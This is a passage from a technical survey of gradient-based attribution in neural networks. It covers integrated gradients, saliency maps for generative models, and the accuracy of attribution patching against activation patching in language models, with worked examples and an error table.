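$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

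Integrated gradients always add up in this way, a property called completeness. As $\alpha$ increases, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \partial F / \partial x_i$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

The total is therefore the true effect of an intervention that replaces the entire input with the baseline. Gradients only determine how the method divides this total among the features.

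The baseline plays the same role as the replacement value in an ablation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's score is near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. A feature that already has its baseline value always receives zero attribution, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore receive no attribution, even in a model that detects black objects. The unit in the earlier example that responds to English text would receive almost no attribution on an English prompt if the baseline came from another English prompt.

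The division of the total among the inputs is partly a matter of convention. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the inputs go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients give it the whole increase of 1 and give $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all possible orders, gives each input half. Ablating either input alone lowers the score by 1, so single ablations would credit each with the whole effect. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that their preference for integrated gradients over Shapley–Shubik is somewhat subjective.

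They defend integrated gradients with axioms, properties that any good attribution should have. Among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal attributions to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several sets of axioms lead to the same formula, which strengthens the case for it, but that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

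Under another axiom, implementation invariance, attributions should depend only on the function a model computes, not on how it is implemented (*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, 2022). This guarantee is weaker for hidden units. Two GANs could produce the same image from every latent vector and still have quite different hidden units, so the axiom can only apply to the layers after the units being studied.

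### What to differentiate in a generator

A saliency map for a classifier can be laid over the input photograph, but a GAN's input is a list of random numbers, which has no spatial layout. Researchers have therefore either used an encoder, a network that turns pictures into latent vectors, or calculated how each part of the generated picture responds to a hidden unit. For language models, they can attribute the output to words in the prompt.

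Gradients also restrict the choice of score. An intervention works with any score, including human ratings or the number of pixels that a segmenter labels "tree". That pixel count changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient method has to use the segmenter's underlying probabilities instead. A language model's choice of the next token is also discrete, so researchers usually keep the generated text fixed and differentiate its log-probability.

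### Saliency maps through an encoder

Brocki and Chung (2019), in *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, brought saliency maps to VAEs, which have no class score to differentiate. They replaced it with a concept vector. For the concept "smiling", they encoded many faces and subtracted the average latent vector of the faces without a smile from the average of those with one. The concept score of an image is the dot product of this vector $z_c$ with the image's own latent vector $z$, and the map is the gradient of that score with respect to each pixel $p_{ij}$:

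$$S_{\text{concept}} = z_c \cdot z, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\partial S_{\text{concept}}}{\partial p_{ij}}.$$

On a large collection of celebrity faces, the maps were bright in sensible places, such as on hats and eyebrows. They also depended on how the gradient was computed. Brocki and Chung used two variants that discard some of the signal as it passes back through the network. For smiles, guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, was brightest around the mouth and chin. Rectified gradient, which also discards weak signals, highlighted the teeth and cheeks.

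Eyeglasses stayed dark in the maps, even though the area around them was bright. To find out why, Brocki and Chung added black squares to some faces and blue squares to others and computed a concept vector for each colour. For both colours, the concept score clearly separated images with a square from those without, so the model had encoded the black square. The map highlighted the blue square but only parts of the black square's edges. The fault therefore lay in the gradient calculation. Without this test, a user might have concluded from the dark area that the glasses did not matter.

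A more basic limitation of these maps as explanations of generation is that the gradient passes only through the encoder, not through the decoder that generates the image. A map for "smiling" therefore shows which pixels lead the VAE to encode a face as smiling, but the decoder may use different units to produce a smile.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, removed the need for a concept. They also took a dot product, but between the encoder's output for the actual image, $f(x)$, and its output for an altered image $\tilde{x}$:

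$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle.$$

Applying integrated gradients or a similar method to this score gives attributions that sum to the squared length of $f(x)$, minus a constant for the baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the attributions on encoders of handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs by replacing the highest-scoring features with baseline values and measuring how far the encoder's output moved. The output moved considerably further than when they replaced random features, and integrated gradients gave the largest shifts in all three cases.

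Crabbé and van der Schaar then asked whether saliency maps could reveal what individual latent units represent. They used "disentangled" VAEs, which are trained so that each latent unit controls one factor, such as the position or size of a shape. They trained 120 VAEs on each of two datasets, with different strengths of disentanglement. Stronger disentanglement did not consistently make the units' saliency maps more distinct. On handwritten digits, the maps became only slightly less similar as the strength increased (a rank correlation of −0.15), and on simple shapes they became more similar (0.43).

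Both the position and the size of a shape depend on where its edges are. Two units can therefore represent different factors but be sensitive to the same pixels, so their saliency maps would look alike. Changing each unit and decoding the result would tell them apart, because the shape would move in one case and grow in the other.

### StyleSpace: finding units by gradient, then editing them

Gradients can also be computed through the part of the model that generates the image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, did this for StyleGAN2, a GAN that computes a style parameter for each feature map to control how strongly that map varies. The face generator has 6,048 of these parameters and 3,040 others that affect only colour.

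For each channel, they computed how much each part of the image would change if the channel changed slightly, on a grid of 32 by 32 cells. They then kept the most sensitive cells, choosing the threshold so that these covered the same area as a region labelled by a segmenter, such as the hair. If $G_u$ is the gradient map of channel $u$, $t$ the threshold and $M_c$ the region, the overlap score is

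$$\text{OC}_{u,c} = \frac{|(G_u > t) \cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}.$$

The square in the denominator gives small regions more weight, because a close match with a small region is less likely to occur by chance. A channel counted as local if the same region had the highest overlap in most of 1,000 images and at least twice as often as any other region.

Comparing a segmenter's regions with gradients resembles the overlap score in Bau and colleagues' *GAN Dissection*, which compares them with activations. If the later layers don't use a feature map, its activations can still overlap well with the hair region, but its gradient map would be blank.

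Wu and colleagues found 1,871 local channels in the face generator, 421 in a bedroom generator and 913 in a car generator. Most were in the middle layers. When they raised or lowered one of these channels, the visible change usually stayed within its region. Different ear channels controlled whether the ear was visible, what shape it had and whether it had an earring.

The gradient showed where a channel would act, but Wu and colleagues had to edit the channel to see what it did. Of the ten most local channels for each region of the face, they judged the change meaningful for all ten in the eyebrows, five in the eyes and four in the ears. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective.

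Wu and colleagues also used the gradients to narrow the search for the channel that controls an attribute such as a smile. They took a few example images and looked for channels whose values differed most consistently from the average. With 20 examples and a search limited to channels local to the relevant region, the top five candidates included a correct one more than 92% of the time across the three attributes they tested.

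### Integrated gradients for diffusion language models

In a diffusion language model, the influence of a word in the prompt can differ between denoising steps as well as between layers. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) introduced Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG) to measure this influence. At step $t$, the score $F_t$ is the summed log-probability of a target text, by default the tokens that the model has filled in so far. DLIG records the activations of a layer $\ell$ with the prompt ($a$) and with the prompt masked ($a'$), keeping the generated tokens the same. It then applies integrated gradients to the layers after $\ell$, with $a$ as the input, $a'$ as the baseline and $F_t$ as the score. By completeness, the attributions add up to the change in the score when the prompt is masked.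 Summing them at each token's position gives one number per token. These numbers are harder to interpret in later layers because attention has already moved information between positions, so the activations at the position of "France", for example, may carry information from other words.

Aswal and Hudelot examined why DiffuGPT-M, a small model with 355 million parameters, answered "yes" too often when the task was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was right on 90.8% of the pairs with the same meaning but on only 36.4% of the others. They used attributions to test whether "yes" and "no" answers rely on evidence at different depths in the network. The average depth of the attribution was almost identical, at layer 7.017 for "yes" and 7.014 for "no", out of 24 layers. The answers did differ in their probabilities, which can be measured without attributions.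 The probability of "yes" answers was high from the first step, while that of "no" answers started just above 50%.

Another task used made-up facts such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus". The model had to follow a chain of them to choose between two answers, and ignore irrelevant ones. Aswal and Hudelot suspected that it made mistakes because it relied on the irrelevant facts. They subtracted the attributions for the wrong answer from those for the right answer, to isolate what favoured one over the other. The share of positive attribution on the correct chain was 15 percentage points above chance when the model was right and 13.8 points above chance when it was wrong, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that the errors come from how the model uses the facts, not from which facts it uses. The comparison covers only about 70% of the answers, because they excluded those that named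 the wrong subject or were not one of the two choices.

In the third task, the model filled in the missing middle sentence of a five-sentence story. Higher attribution to the surrounding sentences was weakly correlated with a result closer to the original sentence, but only in later steps. The total attribution did not differ significantly between the better and worse halves of the stories at any step. Scoring the original sentence instead of the model's own words made more difference, giving a correlation between 0.19 and 0.24 at every step, compared with an overall correlation of 0.013 for the model's own words. Aswal and Hudelot suggest that this is because the original sentence is closer to what the model is writing in the stories where it does well.

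Aswal and Hudelot present DLIG as a first check that takes little compute, and say interventions should confirm its results. For the made-up facts, one could replace a fact in the correct chain and see whether the answer changes. They also review other recent uses of gradients with diffusion models, including using a diffusion model to choose the path for integrated gradients.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

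A simple edge detector can outline the main object in a picture without any model, and its output can resemble a convincing saliency map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that hardly changes in these tests can't explain what the network learned.

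The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers, but the signs of the attributions had changed, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its distance from the baseline. On a picture of a white digit on black, this product is zero across the background whatever the gradient is. Hidden units can have the same problem, since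 a unit far from its baseline value may receive a large attribution even if the gradient is mostly noise.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task confounds the weight test. If an image contains only a digit, a good map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a map for a random network may highlight it too because nothing else is there. The similarity between the two maps would then come from the images, not from a fault in the method.

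Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, each image contained two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. With the trained network, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object. With the random network, the maps highlighted both objects. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the model, and Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer the plain gradient. But their evidence consists largely of example maps, and it does not show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where a map that looks right may still look the same for an untrained network.

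Both studies tested classifiers. The weight test would be easy to repeat on a VAE by randomising the encoder and recomputing the concept saliency maps. A VAE has no labels to shuffle, but one could shuffle which faces count as smiling before computing the concept vector. Brocki and Chung's maps are good candidates for both tests because many use guided backpropagation. The StyleSpace maps use the plain gradient, and Wu and colleagues checked them more directly by editing the channels.

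### A limit on complete and linear attributions

Even an attribution that depends on the model may not answer a user's question. Suppose a model has one feature, and raising it from a baseline of 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 1. In model A, the score rises steadily. In model B, it climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Any complete method must assign the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising the feature slightly above 1 would increase the score in model A and, if the downward trend continues, reduce it in model B. The plain gradient does reflect this difference, since it is 1 in model A and −1 in model B.

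In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. A method is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem assumes that the set of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

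The theorem describes what can happen across a whole class of models, and a particular trained network may behave much better. It does not contradict completeness, since the attributions still add up to the correct total, but they may not show how the score would respond to a change in one feature near its actual value. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete, but the gradient describes only very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which for hidden units amounts to intervening on them.

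*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as unsurprising because it relies on highly non-linear models. The paper's own impossibility result applies to extremely simple functions, where a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to individual features fail. The paper also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features. Hidden units in generators are often correlated, like the many units that match trees or sofas in Bau and colleagues' GANs, so group attributions may suit them better too.

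## When a gradient predicts an intervention and when it cannot

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each one would take 2.7 billion forward passes for a single pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one gradient calculation. The estimate is good if the score changes at a nearly constant rate as the unit moves from its old value to its new one, but it can be badly wrong otherwise.

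### Deriving attribution patching

Let $M$ be the output score as a function of one unit's value, with the input and the rest of that layer fixed. The unit has the value $a$, and a patch changes it to $a + d$. Activation patching measures the true effect, $M(a+d) - M(a)$. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the patch as a small, local change. One can then replace $M$ with its tangent at $a$, the straight line that has the same value and slope there. Moving a distance $d$ along this line changes the score by

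$$\text{estimated effect} = M'(a) \cdot d.$$

If the unit is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the estimated effect is the sum of each coordinate's gradient times its change. Zero ablation changes the activation $a$ by $d = -a$, so its estimated effect is gradient times input with the sign reversed. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses this zero-ablation estimate when there is no second prompt to patch from.

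Taylor's theorem shows what the estimate leaves out:

$$M(a+d) - M(a) = M'(a)\,d + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,d^2 + R, \qquad |R| \le \tfrac{1}{6}L|d|^3.$$

Here $M''$ is the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes, and $L$ is an upper bound on how quickly $M''$ changes between the two values. For small patches, halving $d$ halves the estimate but reduces its error to about a quarter. If the score is linear between $a$ and $a+d$, the estimate is exact however large the patch is.

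The bend that causes an error can be in the later layers rather than at the unit, because $M$ includes everything those layers do with the unit's value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of a neuron's activation function with the curvature of the score across the whole network. The two were almost uncorrelated, so we cannot judge whether an estimate is reliable from the unit alone.

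### Why one backward pass is enough

Attribution patching needs two forward passes, one on each prompt, which together give $d$ for every unit. It then needs one backward pass to compute the gradients. A notation from Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, makes it clear why a single backward pass covers all the units. Let $F(t_1, \dots, t_n)$ be the score when each unit $i$ moves by a fraction $t_i$ of its own patch. If $v_i$ is the list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, then

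$$\text{true effect}_i = F(v_i) - F(0), \qquad \text{estimate}_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0).$$

Computing the true effects requires evaluating $F$ at the unpatched point and $n$ others, with a forward pass for each. The estimates are all partial derivatives of the same function at the same point, so backpropagation computes them together.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, regardless of the number of units. Nanda's example is GPT-2 XL with a prompt of 100 tokens. The model has 48 layers with 25 attention heads each, so patching every head at every position would take 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much computation. Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch each head at all positions at once and then patch individual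 positions only for the important heads.

The same saving applies to connections between components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 of these connections in GPT-2 small, the smallest model in its family.

### Saturation

Suppose the score is $M = \min(1, u)$, the function from Sundararajan and colleagues' example, which rises to 1 and then stays flat. At $u = 3$, attribution patching predicts that setting $u$ to zero will have no effect, but $M$ falls from 1 to 0. Adding second-order or higher terms doesn't help, because $M$ is constant near $u = 3$ and all its derivatives there are 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 give $u$ an attribution of 1, which equals the drop in $M$ when $u$ is set to zero.

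The direction of the patch also matters. If $u$ starts at 0 and a patch raises it to 3, the slope at the start is 1 and the estimated rise is 3, three times the true rise. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found a milder overestimate in a small language model that completes Python documentation. As they gradually moved the signal on one connection from its normal value to its corrupted one, the score rose faster at first than later, so the slope at the start overestimated the total rise.

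The accuracy of the gradient estimate can also depend on whether the patch is applied before or after a neuron's activation function, although the intervention has the same effect either way. Suppose the later layers only receive $h = \min(1, u)$ and the score is $h$. Changing $u$ from 3 to 0 changes $h$ from 1 to 0, so patching either one lowers the score by 1. The slope of the score with respect to $u$ is 0 at $u = 3$, so the estimate wrongly predicts no change. The slope with respect to $h$ is 1, so the estimate is exact. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues use each neuron's value after its activation function.

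Attention is an important source of saturation in transformers. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is that key's score minus a constant set by the other keys. The curve is almost flat where the weight is close to 0 or 1.

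For example, suppose a patch lowers $x$ from 6 to −6. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, so the head stops attending to a token that had almost all its attention. But the slope at $x = 6$ is about 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.03. Adding the second-order term increases the predicted fall to 0.21, about a fifth of the true fall. Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that follows.

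However, a near-zero gradient sometimes predicts an intervention correctly. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient for an attention score is close to zero when the head attends to several tokens that carry nearly the same information. Lowering one score shifts the weight to the other tokens, so the head's output barely changes. Patching that score alone would also have little effect, as the gradient predicts. But neither the gradient nor the patch would show that the shared information matters.

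### Scores that hide an effect

The output score can saturate as well. If a language model gives the right token a probability $p$, the slope of the log-probability with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$. When the model is 99.9% certain, this slope is only 0.001, so the estimated effects of units that support the answer are tiny, even if removing one would change the answer. The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, because its slope with respect to each logit is constant.

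A more extreme case is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from its normal ones. It is useful for interventions because it works for any task. But it is zero in the unpatched run and can never be negative, so the unpatched run is a minimum and the slope there is zero for every unit. Syed and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues point out that attribution patching therefore fails entirely. For a small patch, the true effect consists almost entirely of the second-order term, which the estimate leaves out.

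### Cancellation

The second example is $M = u(2 - u)$, with the unit at $u = 2$. The slope is $2 - 2u = -2$. Setting $u$ to zero means $d = -2$, so attribution patching predicts that the score will rise by 4. The true change is 0, because $M$ is 0 at both $u = 2$ and $u = 0$. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the second-order term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot (-2) \cdot (-2)^2 = -4,$$

which repairs the estimate exactly. The repair is exact because $M$ is quadratic and has no higher-order terms. In a real network, the remainder $R$ can be larger than the second-order term if the patch is large, and Zhang and Wang found one model and task where adding the second-order term made the estimates worse.

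The example, written as $M = 2u - u^2$, can represent a unit that affects the score along two paths. The term $2u$ could be the unit's direct contribution through the residual stream, and $-u^2$ could be the effect of a later layer that suppresses it. At $u = 2$ the paths contribute 4 and −4, so ablating the unit removes both and leaves the score unchanged. The gradient correctly predicts a loss of 4 from the direct path, which is linear. But it predicts a gain of 8 from removing the suppression, when the true gain is 4.

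A gradient can predict a large effect for an ablation that has none, and it can also miss a real effect when contributions from different paths cancel. Kramár and colleagues explain that the gradient for a unit is the sum of the gradients along every path from the unit to the output. Suppose a patch lowers the score by 10 along the direct path and raises it by 9 along indirect paths, for a true effect of −1. If the gradient estimate is accurate for the direct path but 10% too high for the indirect ones, the total estimate is $-10 + 9.9 = -0.1$, a tenth of the true effect.

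Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation in three neurons whose large effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects cancelled most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its indirect effects may have cancelled each other. Cancellation tends to depend on the pair of prompts, so it is less of a problem when researchers average over many pairs.

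When researchers use attribution patching to decide which units to patch, underestimating a unit's effect does more harm than overestimating it. Testing an overestimated unit takes one extra forward pass, which reveals the error, but an underestimated unit may never be tested. Nanda therefore recommends the method for generating hypotheses and worries more about missing important units than about picking out unimportant ones.

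### Large patches and normalisation

The size of a patch matters particularly in transformers because of LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a fixed length before each block uses it. Suppose a patch changes the stream from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, so that $d = (-1, 1)$. If a simplified LayerNorm fixes the length at 1, the next block receives $(1, 0)$ without the patch and $(0, 1)$ with it. But slightly lengthening or shortening the stream has no effect after rescaling, so the gradient is zero in that direction and the estimate leaves out the part of $d$ that lies along the stream, $(-1, 0)$. The estimate for the next block's input is therefore $(1, 1)$, which includes the new content but still contains the old content that the patch removed.

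The output of a single attention head is usually a small part of the residual stream and nearly perpendicular to the rest, so LayerNorm causes little error when a gradient is used to estimate the effect of patching it. The error can be large when a patch replaces the whole stream. Nanda had expected estimates for the residual stream to be almost perfect near the end of the network, where little computation remains, but LayerNorm made them unreliable there too.

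For the same reason, Nanda expects estimates to be good when an attention weight moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and poor when it moves from almost 0 to almost 1. Estimates should also be poor for patches to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, because a point halfway between two words may not represent anything meaningful. Closely matched prompts help by keeping $d$ small. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that prompts should also have the same length and form, since $d$ otherwise includes differences unrelated to the task.

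### Averaging the gradient along the patch

Attribution patching uses the slope at only one end of the patch. The true effect is the size of the patch times the average slope along the whole way:

$$M(a+d) - M(a) = d \int_0^1 M'(a + \alpha d)\, d\alpha.$$

This is integrated gradients applied to a single unit. Because only one value changes, that unit is assigned the whole change in output, so the result must equal the effect of the intervention. It gives the right answer in both examples. For $u(2-u)$, the slope falls linearly from 2 at $u = 0$ to −2 at $u = 2$, so its average is 0.

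In practice, researchers sample the slope at a limited number of points, and with too few they can miss the region where the score changes. For $\min(1, u)$ at $u = 3$, averaging over evenly spaced points that end at the actual value gives 0 with two points, 0.6 with five and 0.9 with ten, while the true value is 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses ten steps between a unit's value and zero. At each step it sets the unit to the intermediate value, recomputes the score and runs a backward pass.

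Doing this separately for each unit would take more computation than patching the unit, because ten steps require ten forward and ten backward passes, whereas a single patched forward pass gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang estimate that running ten steps for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion or more parameters.

The averaging saves computation only if many units share the same passes. One option is to move all the units in a layer together, one layer at a time, so that the computation grows with the number of layers instead of the number of units. But the attributions then add up to the effect of patching the whole layer, and a unit's attribution may not equal the effect of patching that unit alone.

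Hanna and colleagues blend the word embeddings of the two prompts, usually in five steps, and use the same passes for every unit in the network. *MIB* (2025) explains that the network then computes each unit's intermediate value from the blended input, instead of the researcher setting it. The method takes about five times as long as plain attribution patching. It can detect a unit that is saturated on one prompt but not on the blends, and it works with KL divergence because the divergence's slope is not zero on blended inputs.

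However, even when the input moves in a straight line, a unit may not move in a straight line between its two values, and all the other units change at the same time. The result may therefore differ from the effect of patching that unit. Hanna and colleagues found that their scores often led to better circuits than plain attribution patching, but were still poor estimates of the effect of patching each connection.

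## Measured agreement between gradient estimates and interventions

Several groups have both patched units and scored them with gradients, and comparing the results shows how much saturation, cancellation and large patches matter in real models. All of them treat the activation patching result as correct, so close agreement means only that a gradient is a good substitute for a patch. Whether the patch identifies the units that matter is still open to question.

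The studies also measure agreement in different ways. If every estimate were half the true effect, the estimates would correlate perfectly with the true effects, but each would have a relative error of 50%. The list of top units by estimate would also match the list by true effect, because halving every effect doesn't change the order.

### AtP* and the units that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues carried out the first systematic comparison, using Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes it takes to find the units with the largest true effects when units are patched one at a time, in order of estimated effect. With a perfect ranking, finding the top 10 units would take 10 passes. If the lowest-ranked of those 10 were in 5,000th place, finding them all would take 5,000.

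By this measure, plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested, such as patching units in random order, in blocks or in random subsets. It did only slightly worse when the two prompts were unrelated fragments of text, although using unrelated prompts makes the patches much less precise.

Their improved version, AtP*, adds two fixes. The first recomputes attention weights exactly, as described earlier, which takes less computation than two forward passes for all attention heads combined. On a prompt about cities and countries, this fix removed most of the serious underestimates among the attention units of Pythia-12B.

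The second fix, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. If $\hat{I}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the new estimate is

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell|.$$

The sum has only $L-1$ useful terms, because blocking the unit's own layer always gives zero.

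In the earlier example of cancellation, the estimates of −10 along the direct path and 9.9 along the indirect ones summed to −0.1, although the true effect was −1. Suppose that the indirect effect passes through a single later layer and that the model has 36 layers. Blocking that layer gives −10, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 34 gives −0.1. GradDrop's estimate is therefore $(10 + 3.4)/35 \approx 0.38$. This is still below the true magnitude of 1, but the unit moves up the list and is more likely to be patched. GradDrop requires extra backward passes, which help little if no important unit suffers from cancellation.

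AtP* can still miss units, so Kramár and colleagues also developed a way to estimate an upper limit on the size of a missed effect. They patch many random subsets of units and record each subset's effect. For every unit outside the top 1,024, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that do not. If effects add up, the difference estimates the unit's own effect, and a statistical test gives an upper limit for it at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. More samples tighten the limit. In one test, this procedure found the largest missed unit fairly early. The limit is less trustworthy if units interact, because their effects then do not add up.

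### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the size of the errors for attention heads on three tasks, in models from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. In the names task (indirect object identification), they swapped the names to make the second prompt. In the years task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1742 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. In the facts task, it completes factual statements. For the years and facts tasks, they made the second prompt by replacing one early token with a random one.

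Their main measure, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. If the true effects range from −1 to 3 and the estimates for those five heads are wrong by 0.8 on average, the error is 20%.

The table shows this error for plain attribution patching and for two versions of a correction that Zhang and Wang propose. Compute is measured in backward passes, using Zhang and Wang's counts.

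| Model | Task | Plain estimate (cost 1) | One-step correction (cost 2) | Five-step correction (cost 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | Names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 small | Years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
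| Pythia-410M | Years | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Years | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia-410M | Facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The plain estimates are off by between 7% and 69%. The 7% figure, for Gemma on the years task, is doubtful because the task requires each two-digit number to be a single token and Gemma splits them. The next lowest is 15%. The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. On names, it stays between 15% and 22% from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, while on facts it is never below 41%.

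The heads ranked highest by the gradient are also often the wrong ones on the facts task. For a typical prompt on the names task, 78–88% of the five most important heads were also in the gradient's top five. On facts, the overlap was 31% for Pythia-410M, 46% for Llama-3.1-8B and 47% for Gemma-2-2B. Averaging each head's score over many prompts before ranking improves the agreement. For Gemma-2-2B on facts, the two rankings of all heads then had a Kendall correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

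Gradient estimates can badly misjudge individual heads even when overall agreement is good. In GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) detects repeated words, which helps the model determine which name to give. Patching it has an effect of 0.765, which ranks 7th among the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by gradient estimate would never test L4H11, although the list would include the other 19 heads in the true top 20.

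Most heads have smaller errors than the top five. The median error was between 4% and 7% in the four models where Zhang and Wang measured it. For neurons, the median error depended on where they applied the patch. In Pythia-410M, it was 35% for values before the activation function and 4% for values after it, which supports Kramár and colleagues' choice to use the values after it. For the whole residual stream, it was 45%. The estimates for individual sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small correlated at 0.9996 or higher with the true effects. Gradients thus work best for small units, as one would expect from the Taylor expansion.

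The replacement value also affects the error. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement came from another prompt and 13.2% when it was zero. In Pythia-410M, however, the error was smaller with zero (9.4%) than with a value from another prompt (13.3%).

### Predicting and correcting the errors

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term of the Taylor expansion both to predict which estimates are unreliable and to correct them. If $\delta$ is the change in a unit's activations and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, this term is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. Their reliability score divides it by the plain estimate $\hat{\Delta}$:

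$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

A small score means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the earlier function $u(2-u)$, moving from $u = 2$ to zero gives an estimate of 4 and a second-order term of −4, so the score is 1. For L4H11, the score is 1.32.

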